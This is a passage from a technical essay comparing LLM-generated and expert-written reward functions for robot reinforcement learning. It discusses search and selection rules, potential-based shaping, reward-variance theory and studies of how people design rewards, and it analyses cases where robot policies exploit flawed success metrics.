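The Reward Design Agent of Lee and colleagues also trains a policy on every candidate, but it selects among them by how the policy behaves on video, not by its success rate. GPT-5 first divides the instruction into subtasks, such as walking to the package, standing behind it and placing both hands on it. It then writes four candidate rewards for a ManiSkill task or eight for a HumanoidBench task. After training, GPT-5 looks at images from three episodes per policy, together with the reward values, and scores each subtask 0, 0.5 or 1. The method selects the candidate with the highest average score. GPT-5 then explains what went wrong, rewrites a subtask if necessary, and drafts the next batch. A search lasts five rounds.

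Subtask scores can distinguish between policies that all fail the task. In one trial, the robot had to plug a charger into a socket. It reached the charger, grasped it and lifted it, then hovered in front of the socket until time ran out. It scored 1, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0 on the five subtasks, an average of 0.7, whereas success rate would have given this policy the same score as one that never touched the charger.

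An early reward contained the term 2 · exp(−d/0.05), where d is the charger's distance from its goal in metres. Moving the charger from 10 mm away to the required 5 mm raised that term by only 0.17 per step. Based on the diagnosis, a revised reward added a second term with 0.01 in place of 0.05, which rises by up to 0.48 over the same 5 mm.

The table shows averages over twelve ManiSkill tasks and four HumanoidBench tasks, with three training runs each. Alignment is GPT-4.1's rating of how well videos of the finished policy match the instruction.

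| Reward | ManiSkill success | ManiSkill alignment | HumanoidBench success | HumanoidBench alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Design Agent | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | slightly above 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Expert | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.25 |

On ManiSkill, the Reward Design Agent beat the expert reward by 16 points, and Eureka beat it by 13. Over twelve tasks, a 16-point lead is equivalent to solving about two more tasks, one of which could be the charger task that only the Reward Design Agent solved. Eureka's lead over the expert must come from other tasks, so it is better evidence that expert rewards fall short on ordinary tabletop manipulation. The Reward Design Agent's 3-point lead over Eureka is equivalent to about a third of a task. If its lead on the charger task was larger than that, Eureka was ahead on average across the other eleven.

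The conditions somewhat favoured the searched rewards. Xie and colleagues and Ma and colleagues used training settings that suited the expert's reward, but Lee and colleagues used one SAC configuration throughout. Their searches could select rewards that worked with that configuration, whereas the benchmarks' designers had written theirs beforehand. The Reward Design Agent can also start each round from the best policy of the previous round, so its final policy may have trained for longer than the expert's. The extra training probably matters little, since adding the same feature to Eureka raised success on two tasks only from 0.50 to 0.55.

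The gap in success on HumanoidBench, 0.42 against 0.08, is proportionally large, but even the better methods failed more often than they succeeded. The comparison of alignment is less fair to the expert reward. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own, and the expert reward's policies were rated against wording that the reward's designers had never seen. The Reward Design Agent had that wording from the start, and a vision-language model selected its rewards in much the same way that another later rated the policies.

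### What task completion misses

In HumanoidBench's package task, the robot is instructed to push the package, but it can easily succeed by throwing it instead, as Eureka's robot did. The package is an 80 cm cube that weighs only about 2.6 kg. The success check compares only horizontal positions, and the episode ends as soon as the package is within 10 cm of the target, so a thrown package can pass while still in the air.

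The Reward Design Agent did not start with good behaviour either. Within two rounds its policy delivered the package every time, but by leaning on it with the torso, and alignment was only 0.30. Selection by success could have gone no further, because the policy already had a perfect score. GPT-5 noticed the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for pushing by the contact score of whichever hand was touching less. With contact scores of 0.8 and 0.1, a push then earned a tenth of its former reward. By the end of the search alignment had reached 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the expert. (The last figure casts some doubt on the scale. Lee and colleagues write that they divide a rating from 1 to 5 by 5, which could never give less than 0.2.)

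Ni and colleagues make the same complaint with an example about hammering, in which a language model writes a reward with one part for handling the hammer and another for the position of the nail. Raising the weight on the nail's position is the quickest way to complete the task, so selecting rewards by task completion favours those that weight it heavily. The robot then learns to hit the nail with the hammer's handle, and the success metric does not distinguish this from proper hammering.

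The example explains why Ni and colleagues adopted preference agreement, but they report no count of handle strikes, so their results do not show that agreement solves the problem. If completion-based selection had only raised success at the expense of good form, Eureka should have had a higher success rate on Hammer than the code that agreement selected, but its rate was lower. CoRe's labels may not penalise handle strikes either, because they favour the clip that ends closer to the finished task, and a nail driven in with the handle is just as far in. The labels would penalise these strikes only if the hammer's position in the images showed that the robot was using the handle.

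Human comments can correct the same fault without preference labels. Ma and colleagues had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and Eureka revised the reward accordingly. The new policy ran somewhat more slowly than the one selected by speed, but a large majority of the 20 people who compared videos preferred it. Thrown packages and unsafe running are therefore failures of the success metric. They are not inevitable when a policy is trained on each candidate reward, because a judge who watches the policy can catch them.

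### The two selection rules on the same tasks

Ni and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. On seven Meta-World tasks, code selected by preference agreement averaged 83.4 per cent success, while Eureka averaged 75.5 per cent. Eureka also had access to the simulator's source code and used a different prompt and training schedule, so the gap cannot be attributed to the selection rule alone.

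Eureka's own results vary by far more than the 7.9-point difference between selection rules. It finished 24 points behind the expert reward in Ni and colleagues' tests and 13 points ahead in Lee and colleagues' tests, although both used five rounds of four candidates on their tabletop tasks. Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 instead of GPT-4.1 mini, trained each candidate for up to 50 million steps, and worked on a benchmark where the expert reward was weaker. A cleaner test would apply both selection rules to the same pool of candidates and train new policies on each selected reward.

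### Many attempts against one

One objection to all these wins is that the search tries many rewards while the expert writes only one. Eureka may try 400 rewards for a task and RF-Agent as many as 512, so at least one is likely to beat the expert's fixed formula.

Part of the objection is that a reward can win the search by luck. Suppose 16 rewards are equally good, each with a true success rate of 50 per cent, and the score from a single training run varies with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the 16 scores will average about 68 per cent, so a search that reported it would overstate the winner's success rate by about 18 points. Training new policies on the winning reward corrects for this. Ma and colleagues and Chang and colleagues both do so with five runs, and Gao and colleagues state that their five final runs use different random seeds from those in the search. The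 precaution is necessary because when Liu and colleagues removed parts of their method, it often selected rewards that had scored well during the search but did worse in the final test. Lee and colleagues do not describe retraining, so their success rates for Eureka could be somewhat inflated. The Reward Design Agent is less exposed to this bias because it doesn't select rewards by success.

Retraining cannot address the rest of the objection, which is that more attempts find rewards that really are better. Lee and colleagues varied the number of candidates per round on the charger and package tasks. Average success was 0.20 with one candidate, 0.51 with two and 1.0 with eight. The expert reward did not solve the charger task. It averaged 0.08 over the four humanoid tasks, so it can have delivered the package at most about a third of the time, and its average on the charger and package tasks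 was probably no higher than about 0.16. A search with one candidate per round, five rewards in all, would therefore have roughly matched the expert, and nearly all of the advantage came from trying more candidates.

A language model's first reward sometimes beats an expert's, but the high win rates come from searching. On the Allegro Hand, where the expert reward scored 11.37, Chang and colleagues scored 16.58 with a single batch of 16 candidates, 23.45 with 80 candidates and 24.40 with 120. Xie and colleagues beat the expert without searching, but on only 4 of 17 tasks. GPT-4 wrote one reward for each task, or two if the version with an example counts separately. On both benchmarks that Ma and colleagues used, Eureka was on average worse than the expert after its first round and overtook it only in later rounds.

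Experts also iterate, as the designers of Meta-World did. An expert reward is the last of an unknown number of drafts, so "one attempt" undercounts the work behind it. But a benchmark designer can stop once a task is learnable, whereas a search such as Eureka continues for a fixed number of rounds and selects rewards with the same success metric and learning algorithm later used to compare them with the expert reward. Selection by preference agreement has less of this advantage because it is based on the labels and not the success rate, although CoRe's language model does receive task scores when it revises a reward.

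A fairer comparison would let the expert revise the reward over the same number of training runs, but none of these groups ran one. In the nearest experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced Eureka's first round with the expert's reward on several two-handed tasks and let the search continue from there. The result was better than both the expert's reward and ordinary Eureka on every task they tried, including those where the expert's reward had beaten Eureka. The expert's rewards could therefore still be improved, and they were also useful starting points.

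## Why a different reward can teach a robot better

A reward function defines which behaviour is best and guides a learner with limited time and experience towards it. Two rewards can define the same best behaviour and still differ greatly in how quickly a robot finds it, so a machine-written reward can beat an expert's without describing the task any better. Most of the theory behind this comes from grid worlds and language models, and applying it to robot arms takes some inference.

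### Guidance that leaves the goal unchanged

Adding guidance to a reward can accidentally change the task. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describes a 1998 case in which Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle to reach a goal. They rewarded driving towards the goal but did not penalise driving away from it. The bicycle learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it earned reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

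Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer chooses any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential. The reward for a step from state s to state s′ then gets the extra term

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Over an episode of T steps, the potentials of all the states in between cancel, and the discounted sum of the extra terms is

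γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the final state's potential is zero, the extra term changes the return of every policy that starts from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of the policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra term without this form changes the optimal policy in at least some environments.

For the sweeping task, the potential could be minus the cube's distance from the hole in metres. Sweeping the cube from 30 cm to 29 cm then earns 0.99 × (−0.29) + 0.30, or 0.0129, and pushing it back earns −0.007. With discounting, the round trip earns about 0.006, the same as leaving the cube alone for two steps. Meta-World stops its episodes after 500 steps wherever the cube is, so the final potential is not always zero, but it is multiplied by 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, and barely changes the total.

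Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) observe in *Unpacking Reward Shaping* that practitioners rarely use rewards of this form and mostly rely on hand-built terms that may change the best policy. Rewards written by language models rarely have this form either. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes generated rewards that penalize stagnation and lack the discount correction, so they aren't guaranteed to preserve the best policy. The theorem is still useful here because it proves that the two jobs of a reward can be separated, since every one of the infinitely many choices of Φ leaves the robot with the same best policy.

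### Equal goals, unequal learning

Many learning algorithms, including the standard algorithm Q-learning, keep *Q-values*, which estimate the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2011) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based shaping has the same effect on Q-learning as adding Φ(s) to the starting Q-values and training on the original reward. Given the same experience, both learners make identical updates. With the usual rules for choosing actions, they also choose their next action with the same probabilities.

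Shaping therefore works like a first guess. It affects what the learner tries early on, and experience eventually corrects it, though this can take a very long time. Wiewiora points out that if the starting estimates are too low, the learner may need time exponential in the size of the problem just to find the goal once. In a deterministic environment, high starting estimates reduce this to polynomial time.

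Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that even with perfect guidance, learning can be sensitive to the learner's initial estimates. Their learner had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from corner to corner. They set each square's potential to the best return achievable from it, so every optimal move earned exactly zero and every other move earned less. A learner whose estimates started at zero converged quickly, but learners that started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps.

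The failures have different causes. With a starting value of 1, every untried move looks better than the moves already tried, so the learner has to test them all, perhaps several times. With a starting value of −1, a mediocre move can look better than the untried ones, so the learner keeps repeating it. All these runs had the same reward and the same best route.

To fix this without changing the estimates, Müller and Kudenko add a constant to the potential, which shifts the reward for every step except the last by the same amount. They tested this with neural-network learners as well as on grids. Preference agreement cannot detect such a shift. CoRe compares segments of equal length, so adding a constant to every step changes no comparison and F_p stays the same. Two candidate rewards could therefore agree with the same labels and still train a robot at different speeds.

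A distance-based potential can also reward movement in the wrong direction. With the cube 30 cm from the hole and γ at 0.99, the robot earns a small positive shaping reward for pushing the cube less than about 3 mm away from the hole. Müller and Kudenko explain that every continuous potential gives some wrong signals for small movements. These signals do not change the optimal policy, but a robot that moves in small steps receives them often.

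### Learners with limits

Ng and colleagues' guarantee covers rewards that keep the designer's goal and add guidance. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) go further, arguing that a limited agent often does better by the designer's measure when its reward expresses a different goal.

In one experiment by Sorg and colleagues, an agent moves through a grid of nine squares divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the agent to eat as many worms as possible, but the agent sees a worm only when they are on the same square. The alternative reward combines a reward for eating with a bonus for actions the agent has not taken recently in its current square. The researchers searched for the best weights and found 0.147 for eating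 and 0.989 for the bonus.

| Agent | Worms per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.09 |
| Acting at random | 60 |
| Rewarded for eating and for less recent actions | 745 |
| Able to remember and reason about unseen worms | 1,153 |

When the designer's goal was used directly as the reward, the agent did far worse than acting at random would have. It planned with a model that could not represent where the next worm might be, so it had no reason to search. The bonus made it search systematically, although its knowledge of where the worms were never improved.

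In another version, the agent could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The alternative reward helped at intermediate planning depths, and sometimes made up for two missing steps. With eight steps, enough to reach food from anywhere, the designer's reward was already optimal. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a different reward shrinks as the agent becomes less limited. If this holds for robots, better algorithms and longer training will shrink an advantage that comes only from easier learning.

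Their last experiment is the closest to robotics. Acrobot is a simulated two-link arm, driven at one joint, that must swing its tip above a line. The designer's reward is −1 per step until it succeeds. The best reward they found was about −0.1 + h, where h is the height of the tip and the line is at 0.5. With this reward, the arm needed fewer total steps to complete 50 episodes at all but the coarsest settings of the learner. Yet the reward describes the task badly, because an arm that could hold its tip at 0.4 would earn 0.3 per step and do better by never finishing. A learner in its first 50 episodes is far too unskilled to exploit this, and the height term is useful to it.

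A different reward can also produce better habits, not just faster learning. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues put an agent in a grid with two boxes. A closed box contains food, which the agent can eat only right after opening it. The researchers tried 54,000 reward functions. With the best reward that depended on eating alone, the agent mostly waited by one box for it to close. The best reward overall also favoured the moment when a box was half open, and the agent ran back and forth and ate from both. When food was missing for the first half of the agent's life, this reward still taught it to find and open the boxes, so it was ready when the food arrived.

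All these rewards came from searches that scored each candidate by the designer's measure, as Eureka does. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call such results "weak mitigation" because they show only that better rewards exist. The results don't show whether preference agreement can find those rewards.

### How shaping saves experience

The invariance theorem shows that shaping can be safe, but *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that the theorem does not show that shaping helps. One explanation it reviews for why shaping helps, from Laud and DeJong, is that it shortens the *reward horizon*, the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward. When a robot learns to sweep, a sparse reward may come hundreds of decisions after the first useful movement, while a dense reward gives feedback at the next step.

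Theorists recommend exploration bonuses for rarely visited states, but practitioners mostly write shaped rewards. To explain this difference, Gupta and colleagues calculated how much reward shaping can reduce the experience a learner needs. They found that even the best general-purpose exploration must, in the worst case, visit every state at least once. A designer who knows roughly where the goal is can spare the learner most of those visits.

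Suppose V*(s) is the best return achievable from state s, and the designer supplies a rough estimate Ṽ(s) such that

Ṽ(s) ≤ V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s)

A β of 1 means that the estimate, Ṽ, is perfect, and a larger β allows more error. Gupta and colleagues modified an existing exploration algorithm, UCBVI, to use this estimate. The modified algorithm scales the bonus for a rarely tried action by Ṽ, so the learner spends less effort on unpromising states. It also caps the learner's own estimates at βṼ. Once the cap rules out an action as the best, the learner stops taking it and never again visits states that can be reached only through it.

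They measure learning by *regret*, the total return lost over T episodes compared with the best policy. Leaving out logarithms and smaller terms, their bound on regret is proportional to

Hβ Ṽ_max √(|S′| · |A| · T)

Here H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the largest value of the estimate, |A| is the number of actions, and |S′| is the number of states that the estimate does not rule out. Without shaping, |S′| would be the total number of states. In a maze where the learner starts in the middle and the goal lies to the left, a good estimate rules out the right half. Dividing the bound by T gives the average loss per episode, which depends on |S′|/T, so halving |S′| halves the number of episodes needed for the same guarantee.

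Simulations on small mazes supported this. Shaping helped much more in a corridor with a long useless branch than in one where every path led towards the goal. Estimates with a β of 1.2 or 1.5 did about equally well, while very poor estimates slowed learning, especially where only a few routes reached the goal.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives an example with a larger saving, in a task whose size depends on two numbers, n₁ and n₂. If both are 20, a learner with only the task's own reward needs at least 2²⁰ − 1 samples on average, or about a million. Adding an exploration bonus reduces this to 840, and adding shaping as well reduces it to at most 42. Most of the saving therefore comes from better exploration.

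These results concern small problems whose states a computer can list, whereas a Meta-World state consists of 39 continuous numbers. Gupta and colleagues' algorithm also uses the shaping only to decide where to explore, and still aims to maximise the original reward. A robot trained by SAC on a machine-written reward tries to maximise that reward, so a bad term can do lasting damage as well as slow learning.

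### Accuracy and reward variance

The work most relevant to selection by agreement is about language models. Developers often train a chatbot with a *reward model*, a network that scores its answers, and usually judge reward models by how well they rank pairs of answers. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that ranking answers perfectly is not enough to make a reward model a good teacher.

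They define *accuracy* as the share of pairs of outputs y and y′ for which

sign(r(y) − r(y′)) = sign(r_G(y) − r_G(y′))

where r is the reward model and r_G the *ground truth*, the reward that captures what people really want. This is preference agreement with r_G supplying the labels. Their second quantity is reward variance, which measures how widely a reward spreads its scores over the outputs that the current policy π is likely to produce:

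Var(r) = E[(r(y) − E[r(y)])²] = ½ E[(r(y) − r(y′))²]

with y and y′ drawn independently from π. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, variance only on the distances between them.

Theorem 1 gives a minimum learning time. Let V be the average variance of the training reward under the starting policy. The time until the expected reward rises by any fixed amount is then

t = Ω(V^(−1/3))

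which means that it is at least a constant times V^(−1/3). This applies to the training reward and to the ground truth alike. The reason is that the algorithms in question, called policy-gradient methods, improve a policy by following the slope of its expected reward. If all likely outputs score about the same, the slope is almost flat. Razin and colleagues show that it also stays flat for a long time, because the higher derivatives vanish together with the slope.

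According to Theorem 2, for any starting policy there is a reward model r with accuracy 1 and another, r′, with accuracy of at most 2/|Y|, where |Y| is the number of possible outputs, such that

- under r, the time t until the ground truth rises by a given amount can be arbitrarily long;
- under r′, t = O(1/π₀(y*)), where y* is an output good enough to provide that rise and π₀(y*) is its probability under the starting policy.

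A reward that ranks every output correctly can teach far more slowly than one that ranks almost all of them incorrectly. The inaccurate reward works because it scores one good output much higher than all the others. Accurate rewards are usually harder to exploit, and Razin and colleagues do not conclude that accuracy is harmful. At almost any level of accuracy, some rewards teach well and others badly.

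They tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the ground truth. They trained five proxy rewards on ArmoRM's rankings and built one more reward by compressing its scores without changing their order.

| Training reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Five proxies | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59 to 66% |
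| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% |
| Ground truth, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward raised the ground-truth score much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training data, training on a proxy even raised that score more than training directly on the ground truth. With longer training, the gains from the proxies levelled off sooner, and the ground-truth score sometimes began to fall.

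After one pass, the rise in ground truth had a correlation of 0.83 with a reward's variance, −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own outputs, and 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, one of which was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation may not hold in general.

### A touch worth 0.01 or 0.5

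A simple manipulation task shows how large the effect could be. Each attempt ends in one of three ways, and two rewards each score only the outcome.

| Outcome | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| The robot touches the object | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| The robot completes the task | 1 | 1 |

Both rewards rank the outcomes identically, so they agree equally well with any set of labels. Suppose an untrained policy touches the object in 6 per cent of attempts and almost never succeeds. The variances are then

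- A: 0.06 × 0.94 × 0.01² ≈ 0.0000056
- B: 0.06 × 0.94 × 0.5² ≈ 0.0141

B's variance is 2,500 times A's. Since the cube root of 2,500 is about 13.6, Theorem 1's lower bound on learning time is about 14 times as high under A. The actual learning times could differ by more or less than that.

The ratio of 2,500 holds only if the robot almost never succeeds. If it succeeded even once in a thousand attempts, those successes would dominate A's variance, the ratio would fall to about 15, and the minimum times would differ by a factor of only about 2.5. The contrast is greatest when the robot has no successes to learn from, as with peg insertion under Meta-World's sparse reward.

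Multiplying A by 50 would not solve the problem. A touch would earn 0.5 points, but a success would earn 50, so a touch would still be worth only a hundredth of a success. Razin and colleagues put all their rewards on a common scale before comparing them, and found in preliminary trials that scaling rewards up did not change the results, since it amplifies noise along with the signal. However, an algorithm that rescales each batch of scores by their spread would treat A and B alike until the first success, because until then each reward would produce only two different scores. In a realistic reward, other terms, such as a penalty for large movements, could easily obscure A's hundredth of a point.

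B's advantage is also temporary. Once the robot touches the object in nearly every attempt, the variance depends on the gap between the rewards for touching and succeeding. That gap is 0.99 under A and 0.5 under B, so A's variance is about four times B's. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) analyses a case in which this kind of reversal decides the outcome. The ground truth reward gave a mediocre output a middling score and had the higher variance at the start, but the policy settled on that output and the variance collapsed. A proxy reward that wrongly gave the mediocre output a low score led the policy straight to the best one. A robot trained on B could likewise get stuck touching the object, much as Zeng and colleagues' robot learned to keep its hand on the cabinet handle.

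So the better reward depends on what the policy can already do. Razin and colleagues prove a version of this (Theorem 3): for some pairs of rewards, each reward teaches some starting policies quickly and others arbitrarily slowly. This may be one reason methods that replace the reward during training, such as CoRe, get good results.

The example also shows that variance and potential-based shaping help in different ways. Potential-based shaping changes the return of every attempt from the same starting state by the same amount, so it cannot spread the returns further apart. It helps by providing information earlier in an attempt. B gives more total reward to an attempt that ends in a touch, which potential-based shaping could not do.

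Nobody has proved these theorems for the robots in this literature. Theorem 1 covers policies that choose among a finite set of options through the softmax function, as language models choose words, and Theorems 2 and 3 assume a simpler policy with a separate adjustable number for every output. Razin and colleagues say that the analysis extends to any reinforcement learning problem with softmax policies. But Meta-World's actions are four continuous numbers, and SAC improves its policy using learned Q-values, so the exponent of −1/3 may not apply. *MMR1* (2025) supports the general idea by proving that the expected improvement from a basic policy-gradient step is at least proportional to reward variance, but this proof also concerns language models. We can reasonably infer that a robot learns slowly when its likely attempts all score about the same, but the 14-fold figure is only an illustration.

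### When the labels come from the expert reward

In some experiments, a computer produces the preference labels by comparing total reward under the expert's function. It is puzzling how a reward selected for agreeing with these labels could surpass the expert's, because the expert's reward agrees with every label. No candidate can agree better, so selection can at best reproduce the expert's ordering.

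But two rewards can rank behaviors in the same order and still differ in how far apart they score them. If reward A were the expert's and reward B a candidate, B would agree with every label made from A and could still teach an untrained robot much faster. Something like this probably happened when the network that Christiano and colleagues fitted to artificial labels slightly outperformed the original reward.

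However, agreement does not favour B over A. If both were among the candidates, they would tie, and the choice between them would be arbitrary. Any improvement in ease of learning has to come from whatever writes the candidates. Language models tend to write graded rewards with several terms, and CoRe's model also receives information about which parts of the last reward hardly changed during training, which roughly indicates where the variance was low. Selection then only discards candidates that rank behaviour wrongly.

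Labels from a source other than the expert's reward can also correct how that reward ranks attempts. Under the simple two-distance reward, the sweeping robot that stopped 6 cm short outscored the one that idled and then succeeded. Labels computed from that reward would repeat the mistake, but labels from a success check would favour a candidate reward that ranked the successful attempt higher. People can also correct the ranking among failures or among successes. Ni and colleagues took their labels from a vision-language model that compared pairs of video clips, so CoRe did not inherit the expert's ranking and could have improved on it, although it was exposed to the model's own mistakes.

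Researchers could often find out whether a new reward ranks behaviour more accurately or is only easier to learn from by scoring both finished policies with the expert reward. If the policy trained on the new reward scores lower but succeeds more often, the expert reward ranked some behaviour wrongly. The published comparisons on Meta-World give only success rates, which are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

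## The limits of expert rewards

When an expert-written reward performs worse than a machine-written one, the expert may have described the task badly or may have stopped improving the formula once it worked. Most people write rewards by trial and error. They write a formula, train an agent on it, watch what the agent does, and adjust the formula until they are satisfied.

### Thirty people and four numbers

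In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people design rewards by trial and error for an hour each. All had done research with reinforcement learning or passed a thorough course in it. Seventeen were doctoral students, seven were advanced undergraduates and only one was a postdoctoral researcher, so "expert" covers a wide range here.

The task was a version of Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry-and-thirsty grid world, in which the agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. Each participant chose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward with four values, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

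The participants could have used the goal itself as the reward, giving 1 for each step without hunger and 0 for every other step, because all the available algorithms could learn from it. All but one participant still added graded rewards.

In the study by Booth and colleagues, 53 per cent of participants submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task. The study calculated the best policy under each reward directly, which ruled out a weak learning algorithm as the cause. Most of these rewards worked when food and water were in neighbouring corners and failed when they were in opposite ones. One participant gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. When the food was far away, the best policy was to stand at the water and drink for the rest of the episode. The same participant had said during the session that rewarding this state was a mistake for that reason.

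The usual cause was ranking the four states from best to worst and giving them numbers to match, which 83 per cent of participants did. Only 30 per cent talked about how rewards add up over an episode, although the agent maximises the total.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted their reward to a learning algorithm or its settings. The count excludes anyone who tried only one reward or whose final reward was wrong even in the easiest layout. To find overfitting, the researchers trained three standard algorithms on every reward a participant had tried. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a discarded reward clearly beat the submitted one with any of the three algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for about 28 steps per episode and submitted one that kept it fed for 0.2.

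This test finds overfitting rather easily. The required margin is 4 steps out of 200, and the test ignores the algorithm and settings that the participant chose. A reward that was a poor choice for every algorithm would also count as overfitted. The 68 per cent figure is better evidence that people often abandon a good reward than that they tune a reward too closely to one learner.

Their computer experiments give more convincing evidence of overfitting. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a Q-learning agent did with each, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07. They also compared four algorithms in pairs on 107 rewards that the participants had written, and the correlations ran from −0.08 to 0.25. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since each score averages only ten runs, but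 repeated tests confirmed individual cases. With one reward, the algorithm DDQN learned the task while A2C hardly learned it, and the gap was still large after 30 further runs of each.

With both A2C and PPO, the best of the 107 rewards was the one that specified only the goal, so none of the participants' shaping improved on it.

The grid world is one very simple task, and a benchmark designer has far more than an hour to design a reward. But a designer of manipulation rewards also has to balance many more than four numbers.

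### A survey and an audit

Ma and colleagues introduce Eureka by citing a survey of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners, in which 92 per cent reported designing rewards by manual trial and error and 89 per cent called their rewards suboptimal. Booth and colleagues conducted the survey with 24 people, half of whom had most recently designed a reward for a robotics task.

The 92 per cent is 22 of the 24 respondents. The 89 per cent is doubtful as a share of respondents, because no whole number out of 24 gives it. It seems to be a share of ticks, since respondents could tick several answers and 31 of the 35 ticks were some form of yes. Four respondents ticked no, so probably about 83 per cent ticked yes. The question was whether they had seen suboptimal behaviour after training. Eleven had responded to such behaviour by changing the algorithm or its settings, so they did not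 necessarily blame the reward.

Eighteen of the 24 designers said they had judged their rewards by watching the trained agent. Only two had done so by scoring example trajectories, the quick check of preference agreement that CoRe and CARD automate.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) audited the rewards in 19 published papers. For nine of them, they could compare the total reward of a car that crashes halfway to its destination with that of a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed received the higher total. One of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where a crash matters less, but the rest were meant to represent ordinary driving. All eight research teams that described their design process had used trial and error.

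### Which Meta-World reward?

The developers of Meta-World, a manipulation benchmark, rewrote many of its original rewards after users reported problems with them, according to *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021). The new rewards (V2) replaced the originals (V1) under the same benchmark name, and researchers kept comparing new results with old ones, even though the reward scales can differ greatly. In the pick-and-place task, the reward at success reaches about 1,200 per step under V1 but only 10 under V2.

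McLean and colleagues show how this affected the published results for MOORE and soft modularization, two methods for learning many tasks at once. The MOORE result used V2 and the soft modularization result used V1. The table gives the published success rates, in per cent, alongside those McLean and colleagues measured with V2 for both methods.

| Method | 10 tasks, published | 10 tasks, both V2 | 50 tasks, published | 50 tasks, both V2 |
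|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOORE | 88.7 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 65.3 |
| Soft modularization | 71.8 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 65.8 |

Switching from one expert reward to the other turns MOORE's 17-point lead on ten tasks into a deficit of about 2 points. It also erases MOORE's 12-point lead on 50 tasks, although an appendix gives MOORE 72.0 instead of 65.3, which would restore about half of that lead. On the ten tasks, changing the expert reward mattered at least as much as changing the learning method. A claim to have beaten "the" Meta-World reward is therefore hard to interpret without a version number, and V1 would be easier to beat.

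The developers had four aims for V2. PPO should reach a high success rate on each task within 20 million steps. The reward should not dictate motions that the task doesn't require, such as rising to clear an obstacle. Rewards for different tasks should have similar scales, and each reward should depend only on the present state. The developers found the first three aims hard to achieve together and settled for doing fairly well on all three.

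They also tuned the rewards specifically for PPO, multiplying each by 10 because PPO seemed to learn better that way. Rescaling leaves preference agreement unchanged, so the labels could not have provided evidence for or against this step.

The rewards in *SoftGym* (2020) are much simpler. For moving a glass of water, the reward is minus the distance to the target, with a penalty for the fraction of water spilled. For folding cloth, it depends on the distance between matching points on the two halves, with a penalty for dragging the cloth away from where it started. For straightening a rope, it is minus the difference between the rope's full length and the distance between its ends. These formulas mostly measure how far the job is from finished and contain little advice on how to do it. A reward of this sort can describe a goal well and still be slow to learn from. (The rope formula can never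 be positive, yet all the rope scores of Ni and colleagues are, so they must have used a modified version.)

The published ManiSkill results are less informative about why expert rewards were outperformed. Lee and colleagues describe the expert rewards they beat as hand-crafted and supplied with the benchmark, but a difference in success rate does not show what was wrong with those rewards.

### Four faults

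An expert reward can fall short in at least four ways, and they call for different remedies.

An expert-designed reward may specify the wrong goal. Knox and colleagues cite a team that trained a simulated racing car with a reward for staying near the centre of the track, which is not itself an aim of racing. The team acknowledged that the car did not take the best line through bends because it was trained to stay in the middle. The reward for drinking in the grid world had the same fault, and the V1 rewards under which no amount of training helped probably did too. Better training cannot fix this, because a more capable learner would follow the wrong goal more closely.

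It may contain the right terms with poor weights. Suppose a driving reward gives 1 point per 100 metres and subtracts 20 for a crash. On a 10 km trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 50 − 20 = 30, and a parked car earns 0. Progress and safety both belong in the formula, but the penalty is too small. Raising it to 150 brings the crash down to −100, below parking, while a completed trip earns 100. The three outcomes are now in the right order, but the weights are still absurd. If p is the share of trips that the car completes, driving is as good as parking when

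100p − 100(1 − p) = 0

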